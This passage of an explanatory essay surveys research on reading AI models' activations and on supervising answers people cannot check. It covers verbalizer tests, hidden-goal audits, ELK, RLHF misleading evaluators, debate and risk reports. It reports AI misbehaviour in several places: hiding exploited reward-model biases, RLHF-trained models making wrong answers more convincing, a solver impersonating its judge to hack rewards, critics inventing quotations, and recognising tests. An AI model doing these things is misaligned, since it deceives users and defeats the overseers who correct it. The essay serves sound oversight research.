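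In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these sources. They call information *privileged* if researchers can learn it by inspecting a model's internal state but not by prompting the model. They took six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, from earlier evaluations and compared the describers with the same language model given only the text. With a Llama model, LatentQA training averaged 64%, Patchscopes 38% and the text alone 64%. With a Ministral model, the averages were 61%, 27% and 68%.

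They then trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild text from activations, and had an ordinary Llama model answer from the rebuilt text. This method again averaged 64% over the six sets. A high score on these questions therefore can't show that describers do more than rebuild the text, though the result doesn't prove that they work that way.

The next test used facts that only the target model had learned. Li and colleagues invented people, wrote biographies giving each a country and five favourite things, and trained the target on these biographies. In the first version, the facts fitted stereotypes that the names suggested. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people, and in the third, they invented the attributes too. The table gives the average accuracy over the six facts.

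| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts fit the names | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Facts shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Invented attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(Patchscopes produced one answer for each layer of the describer, and a single correct one was enough, so its scores include more lucky guesses.)

The describers did best when they could guess from the name. When they received activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, their answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched the facts that model had learned. The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence, since a describer may be unable to produce an invented word that was not in its training data.

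In the most revealing control, Li and colleagues trained the describer on the invented people and left the target untrained. A faithful describer should have scored zero, but it scored 12% to 45% on the six facts with LatentQA training and 24% to 50% with Patchscopes. Each fact had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers were probably luck. But the target had no information about these people, so the correct answers can't have come from its activations, just as the portrait of Einstein could not have come from the noise.

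These experiments used older describers and models with about 8 billion parameters. In Karvonen and colleagues' own version of the shuffled test, activation oracles for open models were 14% accurate, compared with about 5% without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35% accurate. The prompt contained only a name and the oracles had not trained on the biographies, so the oracles were probably extracting something from the activations. It is unclear how much better than 35% the best oracle could have done, because the target models themselves answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

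### Secret words and a hidden goal

Researchers can also train a model to keep a secret and then try to recover the secret. In one test, based on the game Taboo, each of 20 models had learned to hint at a word, such as "moon", without ever using it. Karvonen and colleagues found that an activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that inspected activations. In another test, models followed encoded instructions they had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier method. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, however, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

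*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers the best reply to the text-inversion objection. It reports an experiment in which three secret-word versions of one model were given the same text, and their activations were passed to the same verbalizer. The verbalizer gave three different answers, and the differences must have come from the activations because nothing else varied. Verbalizers also seem to work on altered copies of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly retrained models and found that reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest of the four they tested.

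Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the fictional study listed this as something reward models prefer. An AI auditor then had to discover the common cause of such habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and no access to the training data, and in under 3% without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools.

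That is an improvement, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained traces of the fictional study. It may have supplied the study from its own memory, as the describers in Li and colleagues' control supplied facts about invented people. An auditor might still find this a useful lead, because the memory came from the investigated model. But this possibility weakens the evidence that the investigated model was representing the study when it suggested chocolate. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

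An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal like this, and an auditor finds it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean audit then lowers the probability of a hidden goal only from 10% to 8.6%.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted secrets may be unusually easy to read, because training on a single subject can leave a strong trace in the activations. To reduce this trace, Karvonen and colleagues used secret-keeping models whose training data was 90% ordinary chat in two of the three tasks. They still describe their tests as narrow compared with realistic training.

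In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, a Gemma model misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. They then gave an AI predictor the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to activation oracles, NLAs or an older tool called a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions for either of two target models. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

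This is a serious negative result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of planting. The task also differed from the one in the secret-word tests, since it was to predict what would happen if the prompt changed, not to identify what a model was concealing, and the predictor could already see the prompt. Descriptions might still help uncover natural secrets even if they are useless for this kind of prediction. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports similar trouble with a simpler prediction. Just before a model answered A or B, an oracle predicted its choice barely better than chance, scoring 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

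Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found more encouraging evidence when they tested knowledge a model had gained from ordinary training. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language, after removing documents that gave the answer away. For almost all of 32 ways of phrasing the question, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. The descriptions therefore brought out information that Qwen did not report when asked directly. They may also have included inferences by the verbalizer, whose training began with summaries from a stronger model. The test does not show whether Qwen used the information for anything.

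### Rebuilding activations from false statements

A description with a high FVE contains enough information to pick out roughly the right activation, but it may still be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows this with two NLAs trained in 2026 for a small Qwen model. One started from Claude's normal guesses about each text, and the other from guesses Claude had deliberately made false.

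| Starting guesses | Final FVE | Final claims that were true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

In the normal NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% while the FVE rose. A few correct words may account for most of the FVE. Even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The percentages probably don't apply to larger systems. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of an NLA's claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were true, although its FVE was only 0.61. That comparison also shows that a higher FVE doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate description.

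Training for reconstruction removes some nonsense from the descriptions. When the experimenters added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting guess, the verbalizer dropped the sentence within 100 training steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell the activations apart.

A false claim that varies with the activation is harder to remove. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a state that occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", which a verbalizer might describe as the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to rebuild the activation. That claim could then be replaced with one about estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only if the new wording changed the rebuilt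 activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was noisy. They could test only claims about the text, because they had no way to mark claims about the model's reasoning as true or false.

The score can also stay high when a description omits something important. If a hidden goal accounts for 0.1% of the variation in activations, leaving it out lowers the FVE by only about 0.001, much as erasing a stroke barely changes an image-quality score. Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training kept improving reconstruction while the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or how a model had solved a maths problem. Penalising false claims about the text throughout training made the descriptions vaguer. A short penalty phase at the end worked better, but it could correct only claims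 the researchers could check.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Researchers can test a claim about the model's reasoning by changing the activation and watching what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the second line began, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They put both descriptions through the reconstructor R and calculated the difference,

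Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description).

They then added a scaled version of Δ to the real activation at the line break. When the scaling was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

Adding a "mouse" signal might just make the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment avoided naming the answer. A system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting difference to Claude's activations, it gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This is good evidence that the state affected the choice, though the behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through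 Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and that the same intervention might work whichever it is.

These experiments also test the reconstructor more directly than they test the original description. A "mouse" signal could change the rhyme even if Claude had not yet planned a rhyme. A useful further control would make the same edit where the verbalizer had falsely mentioned a rabbit. An equally strong effect there would show that the reconstructor can steer the model, but not that the verbalizer had found a plan.

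Changing the prompt is another option. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. Making test prompts more realistic generally reduced these indications of awareness. But the description "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, and a model can recognise a format without representing the situation as a test. The NLA also missed clear cases. In a simulated blackmail scenario, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but descriptions of activations right next to those words did not mention the suspicion.

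### When a wrong description costs little

Anthropic's researchers treat NLA descriptions as a source of hypotheses. They look for themes that recur over several tokens, which are more often true than isolated details, and then test them by other means. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user before the prompt gave any clear reason to, so the researchers checked the training data. They found prompts translated into English beside answers left in the original language. A wrong hypothesis often takes little work to rule out, and in this case the researchers would have lost only the time spent searching.

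Testing an explanation by editing prompts is also cheap. *Would this change your answer?* estimates that a full investigation, with several edits and repeated responses, costs about one or two dollars. If a description attributes the error to the parameter names in randomNum, renaming them should remove the error, and anyone with access to the model can test this.

Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are missing where people most need them, because a released model suspected of deception has no planted answer to check against. This is partly right. An auditor can test for a hidden preference for chocolate by checking whether the model puts it in the next recipe, without knowing the model's true goal. But a plan to misbehave only after release would not show up in ordinary tests. An auditor would have to simulate a release convincingly, and the model might still recognise the simulation.

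## Supervising AI answers that people cannot check

Developers also judge a model by its answers and use people's judgements to train it, usually through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. Nobody needs to know the right answer, so the method can be used on questions with no answer key. But training therefore rewards answers that people approve of, whether or not they are true.

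Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and people approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They approve 64% of its answers overall. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 74% while accuracy stays at 60%.

### A diamond on camera

More careful raters would reduce that problem, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which even careful raters would approve the wrong thing. Developers train a model to predict what cameras and sensors will show, then search for actions that lead to futures that look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so that the picture looks fine whatever is really happening. The model's internal state may contain information about the tampering, which the model uses to predict the picture, and the problem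 is how to extract that information.

An obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, an additional network that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People supply the training answers in cases they can check. A reporter would pass this training if it reported what the model's internal state indicates about the diamond, but also if it instead predicted what a person watching the cameras would believe.

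| Situation | Reports what the model knows | Predicts what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, camera working | there | there |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | stolen | stolen |
| Diamond stolen, camera replaying an old recording | stolen | there |

If people can check only the first two situations, both reporters get perfect scores. A million more examples of those situations would not distinguish them, just as a thousand more readings of the sum would not distinguish (5, 5) from (9, 1). Adding the third situation to the training could favor the wrong reporter. People fooled by the recording would label the diamond as present, so the reporter that predicts their beliefs would match more labels than the truthful one.

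The network learns whichever reporter is easier to learn, and nobody can tell which one that is from answers on which both reporters agree. Systems that describe activations in English have the same problem, because researchers can grade only the claims they can check.

### Wrong answers that people approved

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human approval (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to real people. They chose two tasks with known answers, hid the answers from the evaluators, and compared the same model before and after RLHF.

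For the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task and did not know which version of the model had produced each answer.

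| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The model's accuracy barely improved in any of the three set-ups. In the first, the evaluators ended up misjudging 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than random guessing.

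The evaluators were still careful. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the reading model invented more persuasive evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, and its wrong programs could pass every test a student thought of. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it typically failed the student's first test.

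In the programming task, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had relied on about two simple tests per program. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63), which weakens the objection that the researchers built in a loophole. The reading results are also harder to dismiss this way, since their rewards came from people's real judgements. The time limit is a better objection. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens properly, so haste probably explains much of the size of the effect.

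In a control run, Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness instead. It became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less, so the harm came from the gap between approval and truth, not from reinforcement learning as such. They also tried a detector that had found deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly. It did little better than chance on the errors that emerged from ordinary training, which is another reason not to rely on tests with planted secrets.

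### Training with a critic

The models in that experiment were small and are now old. Developers have also begun to replace human raters with AI judges, and the same thing can happen to those judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on difficult maths problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each final answer was right, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

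The judge's approval rose while the model's accuracy fell. The model learned to add comments impersonating the judge or a critic to its solutions. It did this in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

*Debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to prevent this. Two AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that a false claim will be easier to expose than to defend. In Kenton and colleagues' version, one model learned to play both the solver and a critic that argued against each solution. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

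Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers for training. The critic therefore closed about 45% of a fairly small gap. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

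Adding a critic also created a new way to exploit the judge. In early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, but these leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Critics instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to attack those too, since only the judge's votes affected the reward.

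### Why a critic might help, and why it might not

The best argument for critics is that checking an objection can be much easier than finding it. A reviewer with ten minutes will probably miss a single bug in a 2,000-line program. But if a critic claims that the program crashes when the input is −1, the reviewer can run it with that input and see, without trusting the critic or understanding the rest of the code. A wrong answer then has to withstand every objection that a capable critic can find, which a correct answer should be able to do.

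Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found this benefit under certain conditions. A stronger model answered programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. In three of five model pairings, the critic made the judge clearly more accurate, mostly by reducing false approvals, which fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In one of these pairings, the judge solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5% for the stronger model, so the critic was helping the judge assess answers that the judge could rarely have produced.

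In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and after seeing its objection, the judge checked much less and treated it as testimony. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before using a critic. This is sensible, but measuring whether the critic is better than the judge requires known answers.

Debate may help people too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed people short debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half the people started with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for a right or a wrong answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. *Human-LLM Deliberation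 as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the single-adviser situation.

The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% people would get by guessing. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people, and with a group of that size, 57.6% is not reliably better than chance. Combining several people's weighted votes did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their statistical test does not support this. Debate had mixed effects on AI judges, raising GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but apparently lowering Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%.

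The best argument against AI critics is that when they raise objections nobody can test, such as "This plan will fail in five years," the more persuasive side may win. Training makes this worse because it rewards a critic for whatever sways the judge. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

A critic can also share the solver's mistakes. In their experiment the two were the same network, so the critic was likely to miss errors the solver had learned, and the judge would then get no objection. More copies would add little, for the same reason that another software package could not rule out a problem with the black hole data. Carro and colleagues found a related problem when AI judges discussed a case in panels. In panels of similar judges, minorities gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, while the reverse was true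 in diverse panels.

The evidence so far supports using critics when their objections point to something the judge can check, such as an input that makes a program fail. It gives much less reason to expect critics to help with forecasts or moral judgements, where the judge mostly has to decide which argument sounds better.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Another proposal, *weak-to-strong* training, assumes that the supervisor will make mistakes. Developers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and hope the strong model will outperform the weaker one. This can work because the strong model may already distinguish true answers from false ones, so the labels only have to indicate that this is the distinction people want.

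Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 answers as right or wrong and makes 200 mistakes at random. No simple rule predicts those mistakes, so the student may learn the real distinction, which matches 800 labels, and ignore the rest. Now suppose the teacher makes all 200 mistakes by approving wrong answers that are long and confident. A student that learns this habit can match all 1,000 labels. Training for agreement with the teacher then favours the habit over the truth, just as it favours the reporter that predicts what people believe.

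Burns and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and Elasky and colleagues regard that work as showing that the method is viable in principle. Kenton and colleagues' experiment without a critic is a newer but indirect illustration, because the weaker model, the judge, supplied votes instead of labels to copy. The judge could solve 66.7% of the new problems itself, while the model trained on its votes reached 72.6%. The trained model then learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors, and its accuracy fell. Without the answer key, no one could have told when the improvement ended and the decline began.

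### Labels that agree with one another

A third approach uses no outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for the set of labels that a model finds most coherent. For each statement, the computer asks how probable its label is, according to the model, given all the other statements and their labels. This is *mutual predictability*. The search then maximises

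score = α × mutual predictability − logical inconsistencies,

where α sets the balance between the two.

Mutual predictability alone is not enough, because if every statement is labeled "true", each label is easy to predict from the others. A simple logical rule prevents this by forbidding contradictory statements, such as "The Nile is in Africa" and "The Nile is not in Africa", from both being labeled "true". If the rule also requires one of them to be labeled "true", their labels must differ.

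But labels can be coherent and still wrong. If every "true" and "false" were swapped, the labels would still follow a pattern and give opposite verdicts on every such pair. One known answer is enough to expose the swap. Labels that record what most people believe are harder to rule out. They are also fairly predictable and can satisfy the same logical rules, but they are wrong wherever most people are. To detect this, a researcher needs a question that most people get wrong and somebody has answered correctly. The method's tests therefore used tasks with known answers, including school mathematics.

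Like data consistency in medical imaging, agreement among the labels excludes many wrong answers but can't choose among the rest.

### What a good score shows about open questions

Researchers score these methods on questions with known answers because they have no other way to measure accuracy. The results may not carry over to tasks without checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues call this transfer the most critical open question about debate, and Elasky and colleagues treat it as an untested hypothesis.

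There is reason to expect critics to do worse on questions without an answer key. People can write a key for competition maths because the final answer is a number, which also helps a judge check a critic's objections. A question about the long-term effects of a policy has no answer key, and objections are harder to check. Tests that rely on answer keys therefore select for the conditions in which critics do best.

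*Sandwiching* is a partial solution. Non-experts use an AI system to answer questions that are too hard for them, and experts who took no part in the supervision mark the results. Like a simulated lesion in a real scan, this gives researchers a known truth in fairly realistic conditions. It would expose a system that had learned to say what non-experts believe, but not one that had learned to say what *experts* believe, because that system would be wrong only where the experts are. Using better experts would leave fewer errors undetected but would not eliminate the problem, and neither would adding more questions that the experts can answer.

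### A checked proof and a safe model

Supervision works differently in mathematics, where a machine can do the checking. In 2026, AI systems proved important open problems, and some of the proofs are too long or unfamiliar for most mathematicians to judge quickly. But an AI system can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program called a *proof checker* then tests each step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how confident it sounds or whether the author meant to deceive.

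People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone formalised a conjecture about prime numbers and accidentally counted 1 as a prime, the checker could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof, because a statement may be a few lines long and its proof many thousands.

"This model is safe" is a prediction about what a model will do in situations nobody has observed yet, and it has no formal statement. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no agreed way to test whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken or escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

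Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument on misalignment as numbered claims. One is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not discovered. The reasons include Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. Numbering the claims makes it easier to see where the argument could fail, but each step is still a judgement. The reasons may also fail together, because if models behave well when they recognise tests, both past experience and current results will look better than they should. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

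In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, which will become less reassuring as models improve. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

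That last doubt reduces the value of any reassuring result. Suppose the methods indicate low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 60% of the time when it is high. A finding of low risk then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only about 1.6. Nobody knows the true percentages, because measuring the second would require models known to be dangerous in the relevant way. Researchers can deliberately make models dangerous, but those models may be easier to catch.

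The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues called it relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

Greater access does not necessarily settle such questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the speed of AI research, not alignment, and drew on much more internal information. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations". The redactions covered most of what METR had found most informative. Outside researchers therefore cannot examine that evidence themselves, whereas anyone with a computer can rerun a proof checker on a published proof.
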